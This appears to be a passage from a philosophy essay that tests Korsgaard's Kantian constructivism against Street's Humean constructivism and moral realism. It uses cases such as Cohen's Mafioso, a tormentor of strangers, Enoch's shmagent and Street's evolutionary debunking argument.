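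O'Neill does not think that followability settles every moral question. She admits that her defence of reason is circular, since only reasoning can check reasoning, but she thinks this is harmless because the check takes place over time in free and open debate, and people can correct it. An ideal deliberator working alone would therefore lack the check that open debate provides. Clara could have unlimited time and all the facts and still never have had to give her reasons to anyone who might reject them.

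But Clara could ask which people have to be able to follow her principles. If the relevant group is her own people, a principle of ignoring outsiders undermines no member's agency. O'Neill argues in other work that we cannot draw this boundary wherever we like, because in our own activities we already assume that some people are agents. If Clara's people guard their border, trade across it and negotiate treaties, they assume that outsiders make plans, understand threats and keep or break their word. This seems a good reply to Clara, though it would not apply to a society that had no dealings with outsiders.

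### Cohen's Mafioso

In comments published with the expanded book of Korsgaard's lectures, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso sees no value in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping a promise just because he made it. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he is tempted to run away, but he steels himself and does it. He has stepped back from his impulses, asked himself what to do, and acted on a principle that expresses who he takes himself to be. He could not have lived with himself if he had run. By Korsgaard's account of practical identity, then, he seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing. Cohen concludes that commanding oneself cannot be what makes an obligation moral.

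Korsgaard might have replied that the Mafioso only *thinks* he has an obligation. She admits that this would have been tidier, but she thinks his obligation is in a sense real, meaning that it binds him and he doesn't just feel bound. He endorsed the identity, and he would lose some of his integrity by betraying it. He went wrong by stopping his reflection too soon. If he asked why it should matter that he is strong and honourable, even when he is tempted not to be, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If the rest of Korsgaard's argument works, valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's, and he has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso.

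She says that reflection has its own rules, and that perhaps the most essential is to keep reflecting until you reach an answer that leaves no further question to ask. This is another constitutive standard, applied to thinking about what to do.

Korsgaard's reply has the uncomfortable implication that the Mafioso has, in Southwood's term, "bootstrapped" himself into an obligation to commit murder just by valuing the wrong things wholeheartedly. Korsgaard accepts that he has this obligation and denies only that it settles what he ought to do. In a footnote to the 1992 lectures, she writes that our less fundamental laws don't cease to exist when we accept the laws of morality, and that the more fundamental laws don't always win. She offers no account of how to resolve the resulting conflicts. So although she says that the Mafioso ought to give up his role, it isn't clear that anything in the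 lectures guarantees that his moral obligation outweighs his obligation to the family. She would probably reply that once he sees that the code matters only because humanity does, he can hardly go on endorsing a code that tells him to kill human beings.

J. David Velleman has used the Mafioso to argue that Korsgaard's view concedes more to her opponents than an orthodox Kantian would. *Deep Reflection* defends her and argues that Velleman confuses his own theory of agency with her theory of practical identity. If the Mafioso is an ordinary criminal with a sense of honour, we can easily believe that he has not thought very hard about his code. But if we stipulate that he has followed every question to its end and still endorses the code, Korsgaard has to say that no such person is possible. Street thinks such a person is possible, and gives her ideally coherent Caligula as an example.

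### What Kantians can call a mistake

On the Kantian account, anyone who still endorses cruelty, coercion or deceit as a way of treating people after reflecting on it has made a mistake, even if that value fits with everything else she cares about. Individuals don't decide the content of the moral law on this account. If they did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, evil people could exempt themselves from it. Korsgaard thinks we bind ourselves by the moral law but could not have given ourselves just any law instead.

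She also extends the account to cruelty to animals, which respect for *humanity* might seem to leave out. She argues that a living thing maintains itself, and that an animal's pain is its way of perceiving and fighting a threat to its existence. Korsgaard concludes that to be in pain is to perceive a reason, even if the animal does not know that it has one. When we pity a suffering creature, we perceive that there is a reason to change its condition. If this is right, Clara's original judgement that suffering calls for relief was sound, and she should have given up a different judgement instead.

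The Kantian account leaves a great deal open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Camille values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and these identities give her obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends. Practical reason did not require her to become an artist, though, and she would not have been mistaken to care about accountancy instead. Kantians can say the same about tastes, friendships and most projects, provided that they are compatible with respect for other people. Korsgaard agrees with Bernard Williams that some ways of thinking about oneself are healthier than others, so we could still criticize a harmless but miserable way of life. This criticism would rest on facts about how humans flourish, and it would not show that the person had reasoned badly.

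Philosophers also dispute how much morality the account supports. Korsgaard says at the start of her final lecture that she will have little to say about which obligations we have. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) sets aside whether such arguments succeed, and considers a version on which we must not interfere with other people's use of their rational capacities and must help them to have these capacities. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, praises her account of how morality binds us, then asks whether she has good reason to reject moral theories that judge acts by their consequences. Two people could therefore both value humanity and disagree about whether to harm one person to save five.

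Clara is not cruel or deceitful, and she has coerced no one, but she gives the flood victims no weight. On Korsgaard's account, this is her mistake. She values her own people's needs because they matter to people, and her only explanation for stopping at the border is that her people are *hers*, which is like the tormentor saying that he is *him*. She knows that the outsiders feel cold and grief just as her own people do, and if one of them asked her how she would feel in his place, she would understand the question.

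It is less clear what kind of mistake this is. If Clara's commitment to humanity is part of her standpoint, she has made a coherence error. The error is unusual because she may never have made the judgement that her indifference conflicts with, so checking her actual judgements against each other would not reveal it. This fits Street's description of the dispute, in which Kantians believe that moral values follow from everyone's other judgements. But *Applications in Metaethics* warns that Street may be misreading Korsgaard, and Korsgaard's reply to Cohen suggests a different diagnosis. In it she appeals to a rule about the activity of reflecting, which Clara could break whatever her judgements implied. Clara would then be like someone who is informed, consistent and patient but stops partway through a proof.

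Korsgaard can say this without using Clara's conclusion to judge whether her deliberation was ideal, because the rule "do not stop while there is a further question to ask" does not mention outsiders. But if Clara says that she has asked every question, Korsgaard has to name the one she missed. Korsgaard's candidate is "Why does it matter whether I am loyal to my people?", and the argument about humanity has to show that Clara cannot answer it in a way that excludes outsiders.

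Even if the argument succeeds, Clara learns only that the flood victims' needs count as possible reasons for her. She still has obligations to her own people, and Korsgaard gives no formula for weighing them against what she owes to strangers. She might reasonably send most of her money to victims on her own side of the border, but she would need to be able to give somebody on the other side a reason for dividing it that way.

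## Whether the Kantian argument succeeds

Korsgaard's example of a man who torments a stranger tests the Kantian argument more clearly than the case of Clara, who only neglects people. Suppose he has thought through his values under ideal conditions, they fit together, and he still sees no reason to stop. Kantians say he has made a mistake. They are right only if acting at all requires him to value his own humanity, valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing the stranger's, and these commitments have an authority over him that he cannot simply dismiss. Critics have disputed all of these claims.

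### Whether a source of value must be valuable

In an early version of the argument, which Korsgaard took from Kant, we make things good by choosing them rationally, so we have to regard ourselves as valuable too. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, a defence of Humean constructivism, collects counterexamples to this inference. Rae Langton points out that people who paint things blue need not be blue, and that war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses. Berys Gaut points out that a university president can confer degrees without having one.

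Gaut's example of a president conferring degrees is the most damaging because it fits Korsgaard's view that people confer value by an act that has some authority, rather than producing it as manure produces roses. A Kantian could answer that the president must at least hold an office, and that anyone who confers value must likewise have some special standing. But the tormentor could accept that he has the power to make things matter to him and see nothing precious in that power.

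One objection to the Kantian argument is that something can be a condition of all value without having any value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the objection from the "regress on conditions". Ruth could not value anything without oxygen, but it does not follow that she must value oxygen for its own sake.

According to Barros, Korsgaard seems to have abandoned the argument about conferring value by 1998. The argument in her lectures relies more on a regress of justification. Clara goes to meetings because she is loyal to her village, and she is loyal to it because it is part of her people, but after each answer she can ask why *that* matters. Korsgaard thinks only the value of humanity can end these questions. Barros follows Michael Bukoski in objecting that this is circular. Korsgaard says humanity can end the regress because all our other identities get their value from it,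 but her reason for saying they do is that nothing else could end the regress.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Korsgaard replies to the regress objections that no regress arises if some principles are constitutive of the rational activities we are trying to perform. Silverstein's *Teleology and Normativity* (2016) illustrates the idea with a ladder. As with Korsgaard's house, questions about why it needs sides and rungs end once we know what it is for. If valuing humanity were constitutive of deliberation, as being for climbing is constitutive of ladders, Clara's questions would end there too.

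This answers anyone who thinks that every justification needs another one behind it. It does less to answer Langton and Gaut, because it works only if valuing humanity is part of deliberating. Having *some* principle or conception of oneself does seem to be part of deliberating. Korsgaard gets from there to valuing humanity by claiming that Clara's need for an identity is part of her reason for being loyal to her people. Clara can reply that the need explains why she has loyalties at all, but isn't her reason for keeping the ones she has. Similarly, Ruth would probably have no friends if human beings didn't need company, but if you asked her why she should help Leo, she would talk about Leo rather than the need for company.

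If Clara's reply is right, the Kantian has shown only that the tormentor must act on principles he can endorse when he reflects. This is a formal demand, and he could meet it with a principle of tormenting strangers whenever it amuses him. The Kantian could add the premise that humanity simply is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several critics, including William FitzPatrick, who think Korsgaard's argument already tacitly depends on such a premise. If she relies on it, she can call the tormentor mistaken, but only by being a realist about at least one value.

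### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard concedes that even if the tormentor has to value his own humanity, consistency alone doesn't give him a reason to stop, so she argues that reasons are public. One of her examples is a student who comes to a teacher's office and asks to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and suggests three o'clock the next day, and the student agrees. Korsgaard thinks it is natural to say that the two have reasoned together and made a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have to consult her own reasons and announce a result, and they would go on doing this until their results happened to match.

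The egoist here can care about other people, but he thinks that each of us acts on private reasons and needs some special reason, such as a friendship or a contract, to take anyone else's into account. He will say that teachers and students have tacitly agreed to do this. Korsgaard replies that, on his account, teacher and student would still each have a private reason to be interested in the other's reasons, and each would still withdraw to consult it. She asks why, if people can ever really decide something together, they shouldn't usually do so. We have to share meanings to talk, and talking lets us think a question through together. She sees no reason why we shouldn't share practical reasons in the same way.

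But understanding someone's words does seem to differ from sharing their reasons, as one of Korsgaard's own examples shows. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you can hardly help doing it, and if you picture a pink one, you have misunderstood what I said. The tormentor makes the same kind of mistake if the stranger says "stop" and he thinks the stranger means "carry on", but not if he understands the word and carries on anyway. Wittgenstein's argument, as Korsgaard reads it, supports the conclusion that I must be able to make my reasons intelligible to you. Her case against the tormentor needs a stronger conclusion, that by understanding my reasons you come to have a reason yourself.

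We often seem to understand reasons that we don't share. Two people bidding for a clock at an auction can each know exactly why the other wants it. Korsgaard could say that each must at least weigh the other's wish. But a bidder might treat her rival's reasons purely as information about how high he is likely to bid. She may be a little hard-hearted, but she still understands his reasons.

Korsgaard does better with the tormentor's resentment, because to resent mistreatment is to think that the other person *ought* to stop. But a consistent egoist can escape her conclusion without claiming any special importance for himself. He can say that if the stranger tormented him, he would have every reason to fight back and the stranger might have every reason to continue. He can oppose other people's cruelty without resenting it, because he makes no demands on anyone.

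Hardly anyone lives like this, and Clara certainly doesn't. If soldiers from across the border burned down one of her people's villages, she would think they had wronged her people and expect them to be able to see it. So she expects outsiders to treat her people's suffering as a reason while she gives theirs no weight. She might say that her people are special because they are hers, but the soldiers could say the same about their own people. This seems the most persuasive part of the Kantian case.

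The argument doesn't quite give Korsgaard what she wants, because it depends on an attitude that a deliberator might lack. If a tormentor resents being mistreated, he has made a mistake, since his cruelty conflicts with demands that he himself makes. But the argument doesn't apply to a tormentor who resents nothing. A Humean could accept both verdicts and explain them by saying that resentment happens to be part of nearly every human standpoint. To go beyond the Humean, Korsgaard would have to show that anyone who can follow a conversation must make demands on others, and it is hard to see why that would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a common complaint that her early account is too centred on the self, and some newer Kantians begin from relations between people instead.

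### Agents and shmagents

Even if respect for others were a constitutive standard of agency, the tormentor might ask why he should care about that. David Enoch has pressed this question against *constitutivism*, the attempt to ground norms in what is constitutive of agency. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) explains the objection by comparing agency with chess, whose rules bind only people who have a good enough reason to play. If someone is happy to push the pieces around in a way that merely resembles chess, telling him that he isn't really playing gives him no reason to follow the rules.

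Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he cannot act without trying to constitute himself as a unified agent, he can reply that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and performing shmactions. To convince him, we would have to show that he has a reason to be an agent, and we couldn't get this reason from the standards of agency, since he doesn't accept them. Constitutivists might look for standards in some wider activity that agents and shmagents share. Ferrero calls this activity "uberagency" and points out that Enoch could then imagine somebody indifferent to uberagency, and so on without end.

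Ferrero thinks we should reject the comparison with chess, because agency is inescapable in two ways. First, it has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Anyone who plays chess, gives it up, or wonders whether to take it up is exercising agency. Second, it is closed under reflection. A chess player can leave the game to consider whether chess is worth playing, but a person who considers whether to be an agent is looking for reasons, which is itself an exercise of agency. J. David Velleman similarly argues that we can ask whether there are reasons to be an agent only from within agency.

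We can still stop being agents, for example by losing consciousness, and we can decide to do so. But someone who is thinking about taking a sleeping pill is weighing reasons, and if she decides to take it, she has to remain an agent until she has swallowed it. Ferrero also allows that there could be creatures to whom reasons mean nothing, but they would not raise objections. The shmagent has made an objection only if he is really asking for a reason, and in asking he already takes part in the practice he claims not to care about.

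Enoch grants that we are stuck with agency. He imagines a sceptic who admits that he can't stop being an agent, but takes part half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting the aims of agency as his own. Someone who has spent his whole life in a prison cannot avoid its rules, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to respect them. Ferrero could answer that the prisoner can judge the rules by standards that don't belong to the prison, whereas the sceptic has only the standards of agency. This makes the sceptic's protest hard to state, but it doesn't show that those standards are correct. Ferrero himself says that closure under reflection doesn't guarantee that agency can justify itself.

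Other constitutivists think we should not expect agency to validate itself. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's constitutive norm comes from, and have therefore overestimated Enoch's objection. He explains in a note that this authority doesn't depend on agency's validating itself. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends the related claim that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, Ruth may have had no good reason to promise Leo her help, but once she has promised, she has a reason to turn up.

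There is still a gap between what agents are like and what they ought to do. In his later paper, Silverstein asks how facts about the function or aim of action could determine what we have reason to do. If those facts are already about what we ought to do, they cannot explain where reasons come from, and if they aren't, something has to connect them with reasons. Korsgaard says it makes no sense to ask why an action should do what actions do, but he thinks this does not supply the connection. In his view, constitutivists also need a theory that explains claims about reasons in other terms.

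The dispute matters less to the tormentor than one might expect, because he isn't a shmagent. He weighs reasons, acts on some of them, and can tell you which. If Ferrero is right, the standards of agency bind him, whatever they are. But Ferrero leaves aside whether we can derive any substantive norms from them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by 2019 he thought inescapability worked best as a defensive move and could not sustain a robust morality. If Enoch is right, the Kantian is worse off, because even a perfect derivation of respect for others would show only that cruelty breaks a rule of agency, much as moving a knight diagonally breaks a rule of chess. To say that the tormentor has a reason to follow the rule, we would need the kind of independent truth about reasons that realists believe in.

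### Where the constraints come from

Russ Shafer-Landau, a realist, admits that constructivists might have a devastating argument against his view if they could explain morality better than he can. He thinks they can't, because they face a dilemma. If the constructivist's deliberators reason under no constraints, they could approve of anything, and their results are arbitrary. If they reason under constraints, those constraints aren't products of the deliberation, so there are standards that nobody constructed. He concludes that constructivism is either arbitrary or a form of realism.

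Joseph Raz similarly complained that constructivist tests give results only if we presuppose moral views that we would have to establish in some other way. Mark Timmons, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also cites, adds that different constraints produce different sets of principles, and constructivists have no neutral way to choose between them. For example, Clara's people could hold their own version of Rawls's original position, in which everyone behind the veil of ignorance knows that she belongs to Clara's people but not which member she is. They would agree on principles that were very fair to members of the group.

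However, accepting an unconstructed constraint doesn't always make someone a realist. Street's view of means and ends, which Barros quotes and largely shares, is an example. Suppose a woman claims to have conclusive reason to reach a summit and is fully aware that she must climb to get there, but claims to see no reason to climb. Street says that this woman hasn't really judged that she has reason to reach the summit, rather than that she has made a mistake about her reasons. On Street's view, seeing reason to take the means she knows are necessary is part of making that judgment, just as having a child is part of being a parent. Nobody constructed this truth, but it is about what judging involves and doesn't imply that any reasons exist independently of what people value. Korsgaard holds a similar view about willing an end.

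Constructivists can therefore escape the dilemma if they rely only on constraints like this one. But such constraints do little to rule out the tormentor's values, since they require him to torment people efficiently if that is what he values.

Korsgaard hopes to show that respect for humanity is a constraint of the same type, built into deliberation itself. FitzPatrick and others have pressed the dilemma against this claim by asking what justifies the constitutive norms. If Korsgaard's derivation works, she can answer that deliberation is impossible without them. If it fails and she still keeps respect for humanity on her list of standards, she has either chosen the list arbitrarily or accepted that respect is a standard regardless of what deliberators are like. So the dilemma is no new reason to doubt the derivation, but if the derivation fails, Kantians cannot treat respect for humanity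 as just one more rule of good reasoning.

Kantians can answer the demand for a justification with O'Neill's point that only reasoning can check reasoning. Realists have no obvious advantage here, since Shafer-Landau himself thinks that some facts just are reasons and that there is no illuminating explanation of why they are. The Kantian reply is fair, but constructivists recommend their view largely because it explains what realists leave unexplained, so they lose more than realists do if both sides have to stop explaining at the same point.

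A Kantian could accept realism about this one value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites several scholars who read Kant himself this way. This gives the firmest verdict on the tormentor. The stranger's humanity is valuable, and the tormentor has failed to recognize it, however well he reasoned. But then his mistake is a starting-point error of the kind realists have always believed in, and the Kantian has to answer Street's question about how natural selection could have equipped us to detect this value. She also has to answer Korsgaard's own question about why the value should bind a man who feels nothing when he sees it.

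### Street's dilemma and a Kantian reply

Street argues for Humean constructivism largely by elimination. She thinks realism is untenable and Kantian versions of constructivism fail, which leaves her own. A better Kantian argument could therefore overturn her conclusion, and Barros, who agrees with her about Korsgaard, says he has not decisively refuted the alternatives. But in a 2012 paper, Street goes beyond criticizing particular arguments and offers a general reason to think that merely valuing something never commits anyone to a value with definite content.

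Street's objection concerns the word "must" in sentences like "If you are an agent, you must value your humanity". The sentence might mean that every agent has a reason to value her humanity, whatever her attitudes. That is a realist claim, so a constructivist can't start from it. Or it might mean that valuing one's humanity is part of what it is to be an agent, as having a child is part of what it is to be a parent. On this reading, someone who doesn't value her humanity isn't an agent, but she isn't overlooking any reason. Street concludes that the Kantian either assumes a substantive value at the start or never arrives at a reason.

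Street's objection is that a truth about what agents are cannot by itself give an agent a reason to do anything. This differs from Enoch's objection because Street doesn't think that people need a reason to be agents.

Kantians can reply with a principle that Street accepts, that a person who has an end has reason to take the necessary means to it. Alan Gewirth makes a similar argument in *Reason and Morality*. The reasons that come from this principle usually depend on what a person wants. If Ruth wants a drink and there is only water, she has a reason to drink the water, and the reason disappears if she decides to stay thirsty. But some things are necessary for pursuing any end. Ruth has to be alive to drink water, play chess or help Leo, and she probably also needs some freedom. So whatever her ends are, she has a reason to want to be alive and free.

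Reasons of this sort are instrumental, but in one sense they are also categorical, since no change in Ruth's particular ends would remove them. If they exist, Street has overlooked a third way to understand the "must" in "If you are an agent, you must want to be alive and free". It can be the same "must" as in "If you want a drink and have only water, you must drink water". From the point of view of someone pursuing an end, this "must" is a requirement on what she does, so it is more than a definition, but it is not a claim about an independent value. Street would find it hard to reject the means-end principle behind it, because without that principle she could not say that Alex the smoker is wrong about his reasons, and she would lose most of her account of how a person's judgements can be false.

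The reply seems to show that Street's dilemma is not exhaustive, but it is much less clear whether the reply supports anything a Kantian would recognize as morality. Even someone who is about to sacrifice her life for a cause has a reason to stay alive, but only until the sacrifice is complete. To establish more than this, the Kantian has to say what else agents need and how much of it. Perhaps they need enough freedom not to be subject to another person's will, but someone who can plan and act under a tyrant is still an agent.

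The reply also gives a person a reason to value her life and freedom as *means*, whereas Korsgaard argued that we must value our humanity for its own sake. Korsgaard would probably not welcome the substitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kantians such as Korsgaard and O'Neill hold that instrumental principles have authority only because non-instrumental ones do. Barros quotes Korsgaard as saying that to stay committed to an end when I am tired or tempted, I need something to say to myself about why I am pursuing it. The means-end principle doesn't provide this. Street would agree, but would say that my other values can. If Ruth wonders at seven on Saturday morning why she should get up and help Leo, she can think about their friendship, and Street's account doesn't require her to continue until she reaches a value that every agent shares.

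Finally, the reply does not yet extend to other people. Gewirth argued that if being an agent is enough to give me a reason to want my life and freedom, then it is enough to give everyone else a reason to want theirs. That seems right, but Korsgaard's own objection applies again, because the tormentor can agree that the stranger has a reason to want to be free without having any reason to free him. So unless the argument that reasons are public succeeds, the tormentor has reason to protect only his own life and freedom, and this gives him a reason against cruelty only when it puts them at risk, for example by making his arrest likely.

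## The Humean account: reasons that follow from the attitudes a person has

If the Kantian argument gives the tormentor a reason to protect only his own life and freedom, then whether he has any reason to leave the stranger alone depends on what else he values. Humean constructivists accept this and do not see it as a special difficulty about cruel people, because they think each person's reasons depend on what that person values. The same explanation covers why Ruth has a reason to help Leo and why the tormentor may have none to stop.

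Street's version of the view is attractive partly because it seems to assume little. She claims to show, from an account of what it is to value something, that people have reasons and are often wrong about what those reasons are.

### Street's definition of a reason

Greif and Guardo both quote Street's 2008 definition. On this definition, the fact that Leo's loan is a reason for Ruth to help him is "constituted by" another fact, namely that the judgement that the loan is such a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons.

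Street uses "constituted by" to mean that the reason consists in this other fact. For the loan to be a reason for Ruth is for that judgement to withstand scrutiny. Her values do not cause the reason in the way a spark causes a fire.

The word "judgement" can mean an act of judging or what someone judges. *Applications in Metaethics* argues that Street neglects this ambiguity, which makes her work on constructivism very hard to interpret. The definition makes most sense if it uses the word both ways. The judgement being scrutinized has to be a thought that Ruth may never have had, or else she would lose the reason by forgetting the loan. But the judgements in her standpoint have to be ones she really makes, consciously or not, because they make the reason hers.

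We test the judgement about the loan against Ruth's *other* judgements, so we never test all her values at once, since nothing would be left to test them with. We use only her judgements, not Leo's. Greif traces this part of the theory to Bernard Williams, who thought that something can be a reason for a person only if she can recognize its force from her own point of view. He compared this with giving advice that begins "If I were you".

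For Street, "withstands scrutiny" doesn't require anyone to do the scrutinizing, not even an ideally informed version of Ruth. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) recounts Street's example from baseball, in which Derek Jeter slides into second base before anyone catches the ball. Street thinks he is safe because that follows from what happened together with the rules of baseball. Some philosophers would instead appeal to what an ideal umpire would say. In Ruth's case, her values take the place of the rules. An ideal deliberator would be like a very good umpire, whose calls are excellent evidence that a player is safe but don't make him safe.

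### What it takes to judge

The definition cannot be applied until something determines which judgements follow from which. Street cannot simply assert that people ought to reason in a certain way, because that would be a truth about reasons that her theory did not explain. She therefore asks what a person has to do to count as judging at all.

Imagine a traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, meaning a reason that settles what she should do. She also judges that a plane is the only way to get there, but that she has no reason at all to get on one. Street thinks nobody can hold these three attitudes "at the same time, in full consciousness".

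The qualification matters because people often fail to put two thoughts together. The traveller might decide at breakfast to go to Rome, read at lunch that the trains are on strike, and not connect the two until the evening. She might also see that she has a reason to board but be too frightened to do it, in which case there is nothing wrong with her judgement. Street thinks we cannot make sense of a traveller who has put all the relevant thoughts together and still denies that she has any reason to board. If she kept denying it, we would begin to doubt that she took herself to have conclusive reason to go to Rome.

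Street holds that the traveller is failing to judge rather than judging irrationally, and she says the same of the woman who claims to have conclusive reason to reach a summit but sees no reason to climb. According to Greif, Street never states a test for what counts as judging, but she seems to rely on whether a competent speaker would still call the thing a judgement. Besides the rule about means and ends, he finds only one rule of judging in her account, that nobody can take herself to have a reason to do something and also to have no reason to do it.

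The traveller also illustrates how valuing differs from desiring. Someone terrified of flying can badly want to be in Rome tonight, know that only a plane will get her there, and still have no desire to board one. Wanting an end doesn't seem to require any particular attitude to the means, whereas judging that one has conclusive reason to pursue it does. This may be why the 2008 definition mentions only judgements about reasons, although Street had included desires in her 2006 list of evaluative attitudes. If a person's standpoint contained only desires, the rule about means and ends would not apply to it.

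Street holds that valuing, like desire, motivates people by its very nature, and she concludes that a judgement about reasons is not a belief. *Applications in Metaethics* suggests that she would do better to call it an unusual kind of belief, because otherwise she has to deny either that we can know what we have reason to do or that knowing something involves believing it. Valuing also comes in simpler forms. In her 2006 paper, Street describes a bird that feels some pull towards feeding its young, and chimpanzees that seem to experience one another's help as counting in favour of helping in return. Human beings can go further, because we have language and can step back from such a pull and question it.

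### From judging to having a reason

So far this is only a claim about what people can think. *Applications in Metaethics* reconstructs how Street gets from there to a claim about the reasons people have, in four steps:

- **C1.** If a person judges that she has conclusive reason to do something, judges that a certain means is necessary for it, and attends to both judgements in full awareness, then she judges that she has a reason to take the means.
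- **C2.** If she judges that she has conclusive reason to do something, and a certain means really is necessary, then by her own lights she has a reason to take it, even if she doesn't know that it is necessary.
- **C3.** In the same circumstances, the judgement that she has a reason to take the means withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
- **C4.** In the same circumstances, she has a reason to take the means.

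C1 describes the traveller, though it needs a small correction. Sometimes a person has conclusive reason to do something only because every alternative is dreadful, and there may be nothing good about the thing itself. C2 leaves out the requirement that she know about the means. If the traveller wrongly thinks a train would get her there in time, she sees no reason to take the plane. But by her own standards she has one, because she takes herself to have conclusive reason to be in Rome and only the plane will get her there in time. C3 restates this in terms of Street's definition, and C4 applies the definition.

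C4 gives the traveller only *a* reason to take the means, which other reasons could outweigh. Changing "a reason" to "conclusive reason" gives C5. Under C5, though, a woman with a fatal peanut allergy who doesn't know that the chili in front of her contains peanuts could have conclusive reason both to eat it and not to eat it. Street therefore adds the condition that the means must not conflict with anything the person more deeply judges she has reason to do (C6).

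Street gives a simpler example, in which one creature values only its own survival and another values only its own death. If a plant is poisonous, the first creature has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant is nutritious, these reasons are reversed. The creatures' beliefs about the plant do not affect their reasons, so the first has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant even if it is certain that the plant is good for it.

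The values themselves are neither correct nor incorrect, because each organism has nothing else to test its value against. Greif says in a note that it is an open question whether an organism can make a mistake relative to such a value. Street could answer that the organism itself is trying to survive, so if it eats the poison it fails at something it was trying to do. Whether this failure is a mistake about *reasons* depends on the last step of the argument.

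### The disputed step

C1 to C3 are about what people judge and what follows from it by their own lights, while C4 is about the reasons they have. To get from C3 to C4, Street needs constructivism itself, the claim that a judgement about a person's reasons is true *because* it withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this is a substantive assumption about reasons. As we saw, the corresponding step fails when Ruth makes the judgement about Leo, who may have no interest in Rome whatever Ruth thinks. The objection implies only that nobody can reach C4 just by analysing what judging is, so C4 may still be true.

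Street replies that her analysis is descriptive and relies only on intuitions about "what is and isn't recognizably a case of valuing". She also denies smuggling in a substantive value, and she seems to be right, since nothing in her definition favours survival over death or kindness over cruelty. But the objection was that "what a person values determines what she ought to do" is already a claim about what people ought to do, even though it is not a value that anyone could pursue. Our intuitions about whether the traveller is really judging do not seem to support a claim of that kind.

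C4 is hard to doubt in one's own case, which may help Street. The traveller can hardly think, "By my own lights I have a reason to board, but do I have one?", because for her these are the same question. However, the same is true of ordinary beliefs. I cannot sensibly think that by my own lights it is raining although it really isn't, yet whether it is raining is not a matter of my opinions. So even if a person cannot separate the two questions about herself, they may have different answers, and somebody else may be able to separate them easily. A realist watching a poisoner shop for arsenic will think that the poisoner has a reason to buy it by his own lights but does not actually have one.

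In later work, Street argues that constructivism follows from within every standpoint, so that even an alien with entirely different values could read her articles and come to see that it is true. The second part of *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this would show constructivism to be true only if claims about reasons are true because they follow from someone's standpoint, which is what constructivists are trying to establish. Street might settle for the weaker conclusion that nobody can consistently reject constructivism, because everyone is committed to it by their own lights. But it is doubtful that everyone is. Suppose a woman is more certain that cruelty is wrong, whatever anyone values, than she is of anything else about how to live. Constructivism conflicts with this conviction, so it is hard to see how it could follow from her standpoint.

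### Why Street thinks there is nothing else

Analysing what it is to value something does not fully establish C4, so Street's case depends heavily on whether the alternatives are worse. Her main argument against realism is the evolutionary one, which bears directly on what we can say about ideal deliberation.

Street builds her dilemma for realists on judgements that people in most cultures share, such as that we have reason to protect our own survival and that we owe more to our children than to strangers. People could conceivably judge that someone's kindness to you is a reason to harm him, but hardly anyone does. Natural selection explains this pattern well. It acted mainly on unreflective tendencies, some of which we share with other animals, and these then shaped our judgements. If this process had nothing to do with independent truths about value, relying on it was like setting out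 for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists can instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could detect these truths, but Street considers this bad science because there is a simpler explanation. Creatures who felt called upon to look after their young left more descendants, whether or not there was any truth to detect.

Street argues that we can assess a value judgement only by relying on other value judgements. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we cannot rely on careful reflection to correct them, because it only checks distorted judgements against each other. A realist who says that Clara reasoned perfectly and still ended up with the wrong values therefore has to allow that the same thing may have happened to us, and that we could not find out by thinking harder.

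The badness of pain is probably the realist's best example of a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street replies that this depends on what "pain" means. If it means a sensation that the creature having it is already inclined to see as calling for relief, then its badness depends on that creature's attitude. If it means only a certain kind of sensation, then we can imagine a patient with a broken leg who enjoys it because of a miracle drug. It seems implausible that the sensation as such gives him a reason to stop it, though he has other reasons to let his leg heal, such as needing to walk. This does not settle what Clara has reason to do about the flood victims. Their suffering is bad for them on either account, but she is asking whether it gives her a reason to help.

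Constructivists can give a different account of why our values match what evolution would lead us to expect. Selection gave us many of the attitudes we start from, and truths about value depend on those attitudes, so there is no coincidence to explain. In Street's example, breaking our bones is bad because we evolved to take it to be bad and that judgement withstands scrutiny from our other values, not because we evolved to detect an independent fact about broken bones.

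*Applications in Metaethics* describes a popular realist reply that goes back to Robert Nozick. Acts such as protecting one's children helped our ancestors to reproduce because they helped the children, and helping the children is also what makes those acts right. So a single fact explains both why we approve of them and why we are correct to approve. Street answers that this assumes the moral views whose reliability is in question. The realist can respond that we also cannot show that our eyes are reliable without using them, so Street's demand looks too strong. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* reports a similar worry from Katia Vavova, who argues that the evolutionary argument works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

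*Applications in Metaethics* raises a different problem that seems to me more troublesome for Street, because it concerns her own escape from the argument. At best, her account explains why Ruth is reliable about Ruth's reasons. But Ruth also has many opinions about Leo's reasons, and on Street's view their truth depends on what Leo values. Ruth and Leo's common evolutionary history might make their values similar, but people disagree a great deal, and a common history would not help Ruth judge the reasons of creatures with a different one. She could find out what Leo values and use constructivism to work out his reasons. But then she has to know that constructivism is true, and Street's critics think Street relies on a substantive assumption there. The evolutionary argument for constructivism is therefore incomplete. It gives us a choice between giving up realism and accepting that we know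 very little about value, and we choose constructivism because the second option is so hard to believe.

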